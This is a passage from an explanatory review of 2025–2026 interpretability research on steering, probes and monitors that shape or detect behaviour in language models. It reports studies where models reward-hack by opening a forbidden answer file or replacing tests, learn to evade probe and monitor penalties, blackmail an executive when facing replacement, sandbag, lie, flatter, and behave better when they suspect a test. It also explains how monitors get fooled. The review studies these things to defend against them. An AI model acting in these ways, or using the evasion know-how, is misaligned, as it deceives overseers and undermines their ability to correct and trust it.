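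*Conditional misalignment* reports a result that does not fit this account well. GPT-4.1 models trained with an inoculation prompt gave misaligned answers even when told to be direct and honest. If the models simply followed instructions more closely, that instruction should have improved their answers. But they were trained on insecure code with a system prompt present, so any system prompt may have cued the behaviour learned in that training.

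A more direct test would edit the model separately while it reads the question and while it answers. Zhao and colleagues found a harmfulness direction at the end of a request that affects how a model judges the request. Researchers could lower that signal in a misaligned model while it reads a neutral question. They would have to hold the toxic persona feature at its usual strength throughout, because lowering the harmfulness signal could also weaken that feature in later layers. If the answers became harmless, that would support Wyse's explanation. The persona account would be supported if the answers became harmless only when researchers lowered the persona feature without changing how the model read the question.

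## 2025–2026: using internal features during training to prevent unwanted behaviour

In Nadaf's experiments, removing the persona subspace worked far better during harmful fine-tuning than afterwards. Editing a finished model can also make its text worse, and retraining can undo the edit. From 2025, several teams therefore used directions, features and probes to influence what a model learns during training.

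Training usually specifies only the result, which a model may be able to reach using different internal features. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as underspecification. If two features lower the training loss equally well, the loss alone doesn't determine which one the model learns to use. For example, a model could learn to give bad car advice by becoming careless about cars or by becoming malicious in general. A training signal based on the model's internal features can steer it towards the narrower solution.

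### Adding or removing a direction during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, such as evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or a tendency to make up facts. A language model uses a short description of the trait to write test questions and pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The researchers then run the model being studied under both instructions and take the difference between its average activations on answers with and without the trait.

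The researchers can use the vector to check a training set before fine-tuning. They compare the answers in the set with the model's own answers to the same prompts. If the training answers lie further along the vector, fine-tuning on them will probably strengthen the trait.

*Preventative steering* adds the vector to the activations while the model trains and leaves it out afterwards. This seems counterproductive, since it pushes the model towards the unwanted trait. A simplified calculation shows why it can work. Suppose the model fits its training data best when its activations move a distance a along the vector. If steering supplies α of this and the weights supply w, training minimises

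(a − w − α)², which gives w = a − α

Without steering, the weights learn the whole shift. When α = a, the steering supplies all of it, so the weights learn none of it and the trait disappears when the steering stops. Real training changes far more than one number, so the cancellation is only approximate.

Steering after training instead subtracts the vector from a model that has already learned the shift. Chen's team found that this reduced the trait but also lowered general knowledge scores, which preventative steering preserved better. One likely reason is that a preventatively steered model runs without intervention when in use.

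Helena Casademunt and colleagues took the opposite approach in concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), also from 2025. CAFT ablates chosen directions throughout training, so the model has to fit the data without using them. The ablation stops when training ends. To choose the directions, the researchers look for ones linked to the unwanted behaviour and read the texts that activate them, much as the reviewer does in SHIFT. They reported that models trained on insecure code with CAFT showed much less emergent misalignment.

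Nadaf used the same kind of method as CAFT, removing the persona subspace during fine-tuning, but this also kept the model from learning its narrow task. If the task and the unwanted behaviour depend on the same directions, ablation cannot prevent the behaviour without impairing the task.

### Penalising the growth of harmful features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, left the activations alone and penalised changes in 20 SAE features. To find them, they adapted the search that had led Wang and colleagues to the toxic persona feature, and applied it to layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice. They kept only features that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

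penalty = Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² over features that misalignment strengthens + Σ max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² over features that it weakens

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

Here zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model being trained, and zₖ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same token. If a harmful feature has strength 2 in the frozen copy, the penalty is 1 when its strength rises to 3, 4 when it rises to 4, and 0 when it falls to 1.5. The model can therefore change without penalty in any way that does not move these features in the harmful direction.

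The aim was to train the model to give bad financial advice without making it malicious on other subjects. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated questions from 0% to 40%. With the penalty at λ = 1,000, the rate was 21%, and the model learned the financial task about as well as before. At λ = 100,000, the rate was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. Part of this trade-off arose because the layers after layer 20 could adapt to get around the penalty. With those layers frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

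The same 20 features also worked when the team trained models on bad advice or insecure code in other fields. Across six fields, one setting reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, had only a partial effect or none, so the causal tests in the search were worthwhile. In the team's own comparison, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than preventative steering or steering after training, for a similar loss of task performance.

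These results come from one pass through the training data. When training continued for more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Replacing the model's layer-20 activations with the original model's during answer generation removed the misalignment, which means that the harmful signal was already present at that layer. A new search at layer 20 found other features that could steer the model towards misalignment.

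Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the earlier layers had come to represent the same tendency in another way. The original penalty had blocked a major route to misalignment, but the training data still pushed the model towards another. Penalising the old and new features together kept misalignment lower during long training. A developer using this method would need to keep testing the model as training continues.

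### Probe scores as rewards

Steering, ablation and feature penalties all act on a model's activations. A probe can instead supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write those that score well.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach at Goodfire to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking such claims normally requires a person or a language model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for millions of training answers. But a model's activations often carry information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states it confidently.

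The team worked with Gemma 3 12B and trained four probes on claims and corrections that Gemini 2.5 Pro had checked with web search:

1. The first probe finds factual claims in an answer.
2. The second estimates whether each claim is false.
3. When it flags a claim, the model must decide whether to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes grade the retractions and corrections. Their scores form part of the reward.

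The original model also rates how readable and relevant each correction is, and the reward is the product of these ratings and the probe's score. A correction that gets a high probe score but makes no sense therefore receives a low reward.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of this did not come from training. The trained model by itself hallucinated only 10% less. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which kept later sentences from building on an early mistake. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves. Goodfire's article *Features as Rewards*, which shares the paper's title, reports that inserting corrections into the untrained model's answers already reduced hallucinations by 24.9 points through this effect on later text.

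The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve its 10% by saying less. Its score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while nine other tests changed by at most one point. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 for using Gemini with web search. Gemini judged the final results with much the same prompts that had produced the probes' training labels. The team checked samples by hand, but any systematic error in Gemini's judgement could still affect both the labels and the results.

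### Penalising cheating

In November 2026, Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, extended the approach to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. They call their framework Mechanistic Shaping and write its objective as

total loss = task loss + λ × violation

The violation can measure *expression*, or how strongly a probe detects an unwanted concept in the model's output or activations. It can also measure *reliance*, or how much the model's decision would change if the concept changed. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without relying on it. Penalising reliance lets the concept stay in the activations as long as it does not influence the decision, whereas LEACE and similar methods try to erase it.

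Harry Booth's TIME report, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, describes one of the tests. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open it. With an ordinary reward for correct answers, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Adding a penalty based on a reward-hacking probe reduced this to nearly zero. The effect carried over when the team gave both kinds of model chess problems. Those trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, and those trained with it less than 1%.

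Fel and colleagues also used a reliance penalty to reduce sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They left the preference data unchanged and penalised how much the model's preference between two answers depended on its internal representation of sycophancy. This worked where changing only the data or the loss had failed, and the models kept their general abilities. According to Booth, the models were only about 1/300th the size of the most advanced systems. He also quotes Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Boston University, who said the technique could be a breakthrough but that its usefulness would depend partly on how much human work identifying the right internal patterns takes.

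### Can a model learn to evade the probe?

Some researchers consider it dangerous to train against internal signals at all. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* calls this the "Most Forbidden Technique" and argues that optimising against an interpretability method eventually degrades it. A model penalised for "bad thoughts" may learn to represent them in a form that the detector misses, and could then still misbehave without the developer being warned.

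Whether this happens depends partly on how the probe's score enters training. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and s(y) the penalty the probe assigns to it. The gradient of the average penalty has two parts:

average of s(y) ∇log p(y) + average of ∇s(y)

The first part makes text with a high penalty less likely. The second changes how the model represents a given text, so it can lower the penalty without changing the text. Developers can remove the second part by treating the score as a fixed number when they compute the gradient. The probe's score for the same text may still drift between updates because the model's weights are changing.

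Prasad and colleagues used a stricter design in which the probes run on a frozen copy of the original model. The score for a given text therefore stays fixed during training, and the trained model cannot raise it by shifting its own activations. After training, the reward probes selected good corrections equally well whether they used the original model's activations or the trained model's. Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing the model's behaviour was easier than changing its representations. The comparison used a single training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might give a different result.

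Fel and colleagues tested several designs and found that, in the reward-hacking experiments, letting the gradient pass through the probe's score badly damaged the original probe, even though the models had stopped cheating. Without that gradient, the probe remained largely reliable. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, scores from a frozen copy reduced harmfulness more than continually updated probes did, at the same level of usefulness, and left the concept easier to monitor.

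They also describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept. The concept can move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or remain there in a nonlinear form. A newly trained linear probe can find a concept that has moved to another direction, and did so in most of their experiments. In image models, they found that projection and LEACE could both leave nonlinear information, which a probe with squared terms recovered. Retraining a probe requires new labelled examples of the behaviour, which may be hard to collect if the developer no longer knows when the behaviour occurs.

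In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that models often evaded monitors meant to stop them from cheating. They trained Qwen3 4B on programming problems with a flaw that let the model replace the tests for its own code. They penalised the model whenever a monitor detected cheating, and repeated each experiment ten times. The monitor was either a probe trained on other datasets or a larger language model that read the answers. With both monitors, most of the trained models still cheated, and they solved fewer problems honestly than a model trained without the flaw.

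To see how the models got past the probe, Wong and colleagues also ran it on the original model's activations for the same answers. If the probe misses the cheating there too, the trained model has found a kind of answer that the probe misclassified from the start. If the probe detects the cheating only in the original model's activations, training has changed the representation. In all the runs with a probe penalty, the model first learned to write answers that the probe misclassified, and its representations shifted later, when cheating was already common. They shifted even though the probe affected training only through the reward, which earlier work had suggested was not enough to cause such a change.

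A frozen copy would have removed the incentive for the later shift, but not stopped the cheating from starting, because the probe already misjudged those answers in the original model. The ratings for readability and relevance in Prasad's reward address part of this problem by limiting the kinds of text the model can use to satisfy the probe. Hallucination may also have been an easier case, if correcting a false claim was simpler for the model than finding text that fooled the probe.

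Wong and colleagues then simulated monitors that made random mistakes. Monitors with only 70% or 90% accuracy prevented cheating as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The rewards help explain this. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for running at all. If a penalty cancels the 3 points in nine cases out of ten, cheating earns on average

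0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt earned about 1.25 points on average, so cheating gave no advantage. But a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, so a model that learns to write only the kind of answer the monitor misses can earn the full 3.5 points each time. High accuracy before training therefore does not reliably show that a monitor will work well as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report a more extreme case. Their probe identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they added its score to the reward.

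In Wong's experiments, a probe trained on examples of the same kind of cheating did much better. It suppressed cheating both when the team repeated the training runs that had supplied its examples and when they reordered the training data. The model's representations did not shift away from the probe in the repeated runs. In the reordered runs, they shifted by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the 0.24 shift with the unsuccessful probe. A model can thus stop cheating even as the probe becomes less reliable. Fel and colleagues also found this when they let the gradient pass through the probe.

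Monitors that intervened more often or imposed heavier penalties suppressed more cheating but also taught the model more about how to avoid detection. Including easier problems reduced cheating with or without a monitor, probably because honest work then earned more reward. The team used these findings to design better monitors for two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing biographies. Some of these monitors held cheating at the level seen before training.

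### Cheating that is visible in the output

A probe also has to be more useful than reading the answer. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* tested this with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic problems. A flaw in the reward let the model score points with a particular wrong number. The model ignored the flaw at first, so the author put that number in the prompt and made the correct calculation harder. Within about five training steps, the model always copied the number instead of calculating.

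A probe on the activations detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998, but a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt was right every time. The probe also gave no early warning, since its AUC was 0.565, close to chance, at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

In a further experiment, the model had to show several steps of working, which was intended to produce cheating that was harder to see. The reward did not depend on whether those steps were correct, so the model could have invented them and still copied the number, but it hardly ever did. Its honest accuracy rose from 78% to 91%, apparently because it already produced some honest working but no convincing false working. These were single training runs on a toy task, and a larger model might well learn to disguise its cheating.

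Similarly, success on Goodfire's maths puzzles does not show that a probe was necessary, because the forbidden action was opening a file, which ordinary software can usually record. The case for probes is stronger for hallucination, because no inexpensive program can check every factual claim in a long answer.

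## 2025–2026: deception, flattery, desperation and test awareness

Deception is hard to label because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, and researchers can only infer what a language model believes. Flattery, blackmail under pressure and good behaviour during a safety test are hard to label for similar reasons, because each depends on how the model interprets its situation. Early SAE work found features that could trigger deception or flattery. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how well internal signals detect such behaviour in new situations, and what happens when researchers change those signals.

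### A probe for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes to detect deception. The main version, as described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), was trained on simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each fact appeared once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The wording of the fact was the same both times, so the probe had to learn from how the instruction changed the activations. The probe ignored the last five tokens of each statement, which would have revealed whether the statement was true.

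The test scenarios were more realistic. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe separated deceptive from honest responses with an AUC above 0.96.

The original study reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive responses when it falsely flagged 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. AUC does not depend on a threshold, so a probe with a high AUC can still miss many deceptive responses in practice.

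Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten sets of responses from Gemma 2 9B, and its AUC averaged only 0.689. The AUC was 0.984 when the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374, worse than guessing, on one set of lies told under pressure. The probe also tended to flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

The team then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. The best single probe raised the average AUC to 0.721. When the team chose a different probe for each dataset, from a set designed for particular kinds of deception such as bluffing or concealment, the average AUC rose to 0.797. This is an upper limit, because the team chose each probe by its score on the test data.

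Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe can therefore easily detect the kind of deception it was trained on with labelled examples, but it may miss other kinds. Natarajan and colleagues advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them most and build a probe for it. Kumar (2026) likewise reports in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes for Gemma 3 models score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but are fragile when the type of data changes.

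### Lies, mistakes and role-play

According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), older honesty tests often labelled a model's lack of knowledge as active deception. Researchers can exclude most honest mistakes by first asking each question under a neutral prompt and keeping only the questions the model answers correctly.

Other ambiguities are harder to remove. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind discuss three in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*:

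- A misleading response may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner will think. A poker player bluffs because of the effect on an opponent's beliefs. Telling the two apart requires changing the situation, for example by making the owner visibly sceptical, to see whether the behaviour adapts.
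- A model told to play a deceptive character may simply be following instructions in a story.
- A prompt may change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere.

A model trained to make false statements may not be lying. If it is fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green, it might come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words without internally representing them as false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that they held beliefs contradicting their statements.

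They therefore built 13 models whose reasoning text reveals the hidden belief. One believes the user is female. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. On ordinary prompted lies, three detectors that read activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the 13 trained models, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning text scored 0.82, but the team had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. This circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection.

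von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested role-play directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave three models 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even when it fits the persona, because a user sees the same false claim either way.

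The table shows AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. In the first test, true answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both kinds of answer followed the persona prompt. In the third, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, a model told to use square brackets answered 7 + 6 with either "(13)" or "[11]".

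| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (the 2025 probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, including some where instructions demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

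An AUC of 0.170 means that the 2025 probe ranked the obedient wrong answer as more honest in 83% of comparisons. It had apparently learned to detect something close to "the model is doing as it should", which usually accompanies honesty. The team's own probe, in the last row, has a perfect score in the third column, but its training data deliberately separated truth from obedience, so the persona result is a better test. Other confounders probably remain, because on Gemma 4 the follow-up probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's tests for confounders but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt.

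The studies also differ on what a detector should flag. Natarajan and colleagues count an alarm on harmless role-play as an error, but von Klinski and colleagues want an alarm whenever a persona states a falsehood, so no single threshold can satisfy both criteria.

### Agreement and praise

Sycophancy can also produce false statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four but missed sycophantic lies. Probes trained on every kind together did detect them. Sycophantic lies were less distinct from other falsehoods in models without chat training, which suggests that chat training makes models represent the two more differently.

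*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compared giving in to a user who is wrong, agreeing with one who is right and praising the user excessively, using a controlled set of examples that varied correctness, agreement and praise separately. The three behaviours had distinct difference-of-means directions, and steering along one changed that behaviour without disrupting the other two. A developer could therefore reduce false agreement without making the model contradict users who are right.

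The same result means that an edit to reduce agreement may leave flattery unchanged. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of a user's work, which a model can do without changing its position. Outside the controlled examples, the evidence for separate directions is weaker for praise than for agreement. The 2025 study also tested only linear methods.

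In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (May 2026) asked whether reducing agreement requires a purpose-built direction. They compared a targeted vector, built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers, with ready-made vectors from the library published with *The Assistant Axis*. Each ready-made vector is the difference between a model's activations in a role, such as a sceptic or a judge, and its activations as the default assistant.

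The test used 300 philosophy questions in which the user first states an opinion. The sycophancy score is the log probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion, minus that of the other answer. The table gives the change in this score from the unsteered model, with the percentage-point change in the share of sycophantic answers in brackets.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
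| Targeted | −0.88 (−8.9) | −1.97 (−20.9) |
| Skeptic | −0.71 (−9.6) | −1.82 (−18.1) |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 (−8.7) | −2.27 (−16.6) |
| Judge | −0.56 (−9.3) | −1.70 (−4.4) |
| Ten random vectors, average | −0.15 (+3.0) | −0.76 (−1.6) |

The three roles achieved 68% of the targeted vector's effect on the score in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Measured by the answers the models actually chose, the roles matched the targeted vector in Gemma but achieved only about 62% of its effect in Qwen. Random vectors also had large and variable effects in Qwen, so part of the improvement there may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

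The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. As with refusal, this does not show that they act through separate mechanisms. A role's name was an unreliable guide to which steering direction would reduce sycophancy. Steering towards "Scientist" reduced it in Gemma, but Qwen required steering away from that role.

With the Skeptic or Judge vector, Qwen still answered all 16 factual test questions correctly, so it had not started to contradict everything. But the test was small, and the team did not measure general ability. The ready-made vectors still needed sycophancy examples to set their strength, and the comparison did not include the sycophancy persona vector of Runjin Chen and colleagues.

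### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Pressure can also change a model's behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested whether they affect its conduct. They found the vectors in four steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion.
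2. They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for one emotion.
3. They subtracted the average across all emotions, which leaves what is particular to one.
4. They removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, changing only the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed the vectors' activation.

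In the main test, Claude played an AI system at a company. It learned from emails that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In a second test, it received programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, such as adding up a list faster than the computer allowed, but a shortcut would pass the checks. The table shows results at a steering strength of 0.05, meaning that the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation.

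| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Cheating on the list task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 |
| Towards "desperate" | 72 | 100 |
| Away from "desperate" | 0 | 0 |
| Towards "calm" | 0 | 0 |
| Away from "calm" | 66 | 100 |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which suggests that the effect of "desperate" is specific and not the result of a generally negative mood. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was also more active on versions of the blackmail scenario that led to more blackmail, which is some evidence that it contributes to the behaviour under normal conditions.

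The steered model sometimes cheated with no sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss the cause. Monitoring the vector might reveal it, but the study did not measure how often this would raise false alarms.

Steering Claude towards "calm", which otherwise looks useful for safety, made it more sycophantic, as did steering towards "happy" or "loving". Steering away from these emotions made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, Claude normally disagreed politely, but with "loving" strengthened it called the ability a "profound gift". A permanent edit to one emotion could therefore replace one problem with another. Deleting an emotion concept altogether could also make Claude worse at understanding a desperate user.

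Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves in ways modelled on a person under the influence of an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts help produce this behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they warn that the mechanisms may differ greatly from those of human emotions. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a user's or a fictional character's. The team found no lasting pattern of activity that represents the assistant's own mood, although the model could still track that mood by attending to earlier tokens.

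### Turning activations into text

The blackmail results come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The released version never blackmailed anyone in this scenario because, according to Sofroniew and colleagues, it was too aware that it might be in a test. This is called test awareness or evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers can search its reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but it may recognise a test without writing that it has.

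Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built a tool for reading such unspoken information, which they describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles an SAE but uses ordinary text in place of a list of features. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V receives one activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor R reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

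loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

R learns by ordinary regression, and V by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when R rebuilds the activation more accurately from V's description. Before this stage, both parts train on written summaries of the text that produced each activation, because V produced nonsense without them. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

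The loss rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true or readable descriptions, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced reconstruction accuracy only slightly, which is evidence against this. But the descriptions often contain invented details. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general themes were correct about 64% of the time, and specific quotations or numbers only 24%. The team therefore looks for themes that recur across tokens and checks them by other means.

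One such check helped distinguish a lie from a less deliberate error. A rigged calculator gave Claude Opus 4.6 the result 492, and Claude reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. They also suggested that Claude had worked out 491 beforehand, and an attribution graph supported this. The team concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive the user.

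To measure test awareness in Opus 4.6, the team took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grading model read their descriptions. A response counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test. The blackmail evaluation was the only one in which it mentioned a test in more than 5% of responses.

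The 5% line comes from a comparison with real use, where the method flagged 2 of 50 coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. A response counts as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions is flagged, so the measure is sensitive to mistakes. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The measure can also miss awareness, as it did in the blackmail evaluation, where the measured rate was lower than the rate at which Claude mentioned the test because the randomly chosen tokens often missed the mention.

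Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measured rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where the team tried it, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This supports using the measure for comparisons, but it does not show that a rate of 20% means Claude assigns a 20% probability to being tested. Nine of the 16 evaluations measured ability rather than alignment, and a model can recognise the format of a well-known science exam without representing it as a test of honesty.

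### Suppressing test awareness

During its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also tried to make the model less aware of being tested. It computed steering vectors by taking the activations on a prompt saying the model was being tested and subtracting those on a matched control prompt. It then subtracted these vectors from the model's activations at every layer in nine alignment evaluations. In six, the model showed almost no test awareness even without steering. In the other three, both verbalized and NLA-measured awareness fell steadily as the steering grew stronger.

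The clearest reported result on whether reducing test awareness makes behaviour worse comes from an earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which edited the models' reasoning text rather than their activations. According to The Decoder, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. The article also says that Anthropic observed similar behaviour in its own tests of Opus 4.6 and earlier models, but gives no rates.

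These results suggest that some good behaviour depends on the model's belief that it is being watched. However, a vector taken from prompts about testing may also represent caution, attention to rules or the expectation of a grader. Subtracting it could therefore make the model careless without changing its belief about being watched. Comparing the vector's effects with those of random vectors and general caution vectors would help narrow down the cause. Removing sentences from the model's reasoning has a similar weakness, because those sentences may also contain its reasons for behaving well.

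The fall in NLA-measured awareness does not prove that the model is less aware of being tested, because steering directly changes the activations that the NLA reads. The fall in spoken awareness is more independent evidence, but a model could stop mentioning a test and still respond to it. Strong steering may also make the model less suspicious than it would ever be in ordinary use. The rate of bad behaviour under steering is therefore a useful warning, but not an estimate of how often the released model will misbehave.

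## 2025–2026: the attention heads and neurons that produce refusal

The refusal direction describes how a model's activations differ when it refuses, but not which components cause the difference. The residual stream is the sum of many components' outputs, so a vector along that direction could come from one attention head or from thousands of neurons. Other components must first detect the harmful part of the request. To strengthen refusal by changing a few weights, researchers need to know which components detect harm, which produce refusal, and how they are connected.

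Researchers began work on this question in 2024, studying heads and neurons separately. Zhenhong Zhou and colleagues scored each attention head by how much the probability of refusal fell when they switched it off. Jianhui Chen and colleagues compared a model's neurons with and without safety training, and called those whose activations differed most on harmful requests "safety neurons". In *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu, Fu and colleagues object that such methods tend to find isolated components instead of a complete circuit.

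### From a harmful word to a refusal

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) proposed a circuit in which harmful detection heads attend to the harmful part of a request, safety neurons strengthen the resulting signal, and refusal heads help turn it into a refusal. They looked for these components in six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 51 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ by one word, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other.

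To find the detection heads, they measured how much attention the last token of the prompt pays to that word:

detection score = average of (attention to the harmful word − attention to its neutral substitute)

If a head gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model", the pair contributes 0.25 to the head's score. If it gives 0.30 to both, the pair contributes 0, because the head attends to that position whatever the word is.

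The other two groups come from the model's responses. At each layer, the team computed a difference-of-means refusal direction d from the responses to harmful and neutral prompts. For each head or neuron, they then averaged the vector o that it adds to the residual stream during a response:

alignment = average of o · d over responses to harmful prompts

The heads and neurons with the highest alignment are called refusal heads and safety neurons, respectively. Because the score uses only responses to harmful prompts, a component that adds the same vector to every response can also score highly. At the end of the prompt, the refusal heads in Llama 2 contributed 0.235 along the direction for harmful prompts and still contributed 0.148 for neutral ones. The gap was much wider in Qwen3, where they contributed 0.976 for harmful prompts and 0.259 for neutral ones.

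The detection heads were more selective. In Llama 2, their contribution was 0.065 for harmful prompts, 0.020 for neutral ones and 0.017 for harmless requests written to sound harmful, so they respond to more than alarming words.

To test whether the groups are connected, Chu and colleagues removed detection heads or safety neurons and measured how strongly the refusal heads wrote along the refusal direction. The refusal heads' contribution fell sharply, especially without the safety neurons. Removing the same number of random components had little effect, averaged over ten draws. But the random components came from the whole network, whereas the detection heads lie mostly in early and middle layers. A component in a later layer than a refusal head can hardly affect it, so a fairer control would have matched the number of components removed from each layer.

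The team used activation patching to measure how much the detection heads affect the refusal heads. In five of the models, copying the detection heads' output from the neutral run into the harmful run closed 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap between the two runs in the refusal heads' contribution. Copying it from the harmful run into the neutral run closed 39.4% to 70.6%. The detection heads can thus produce much of the refusal signal, but most of it remains when their information about the harmful word is removed, so other components must carry that information too. In Llama 3, the two figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%, so the proposed pathway explains little of its refusal behaviour.

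### Strengthening the circuit

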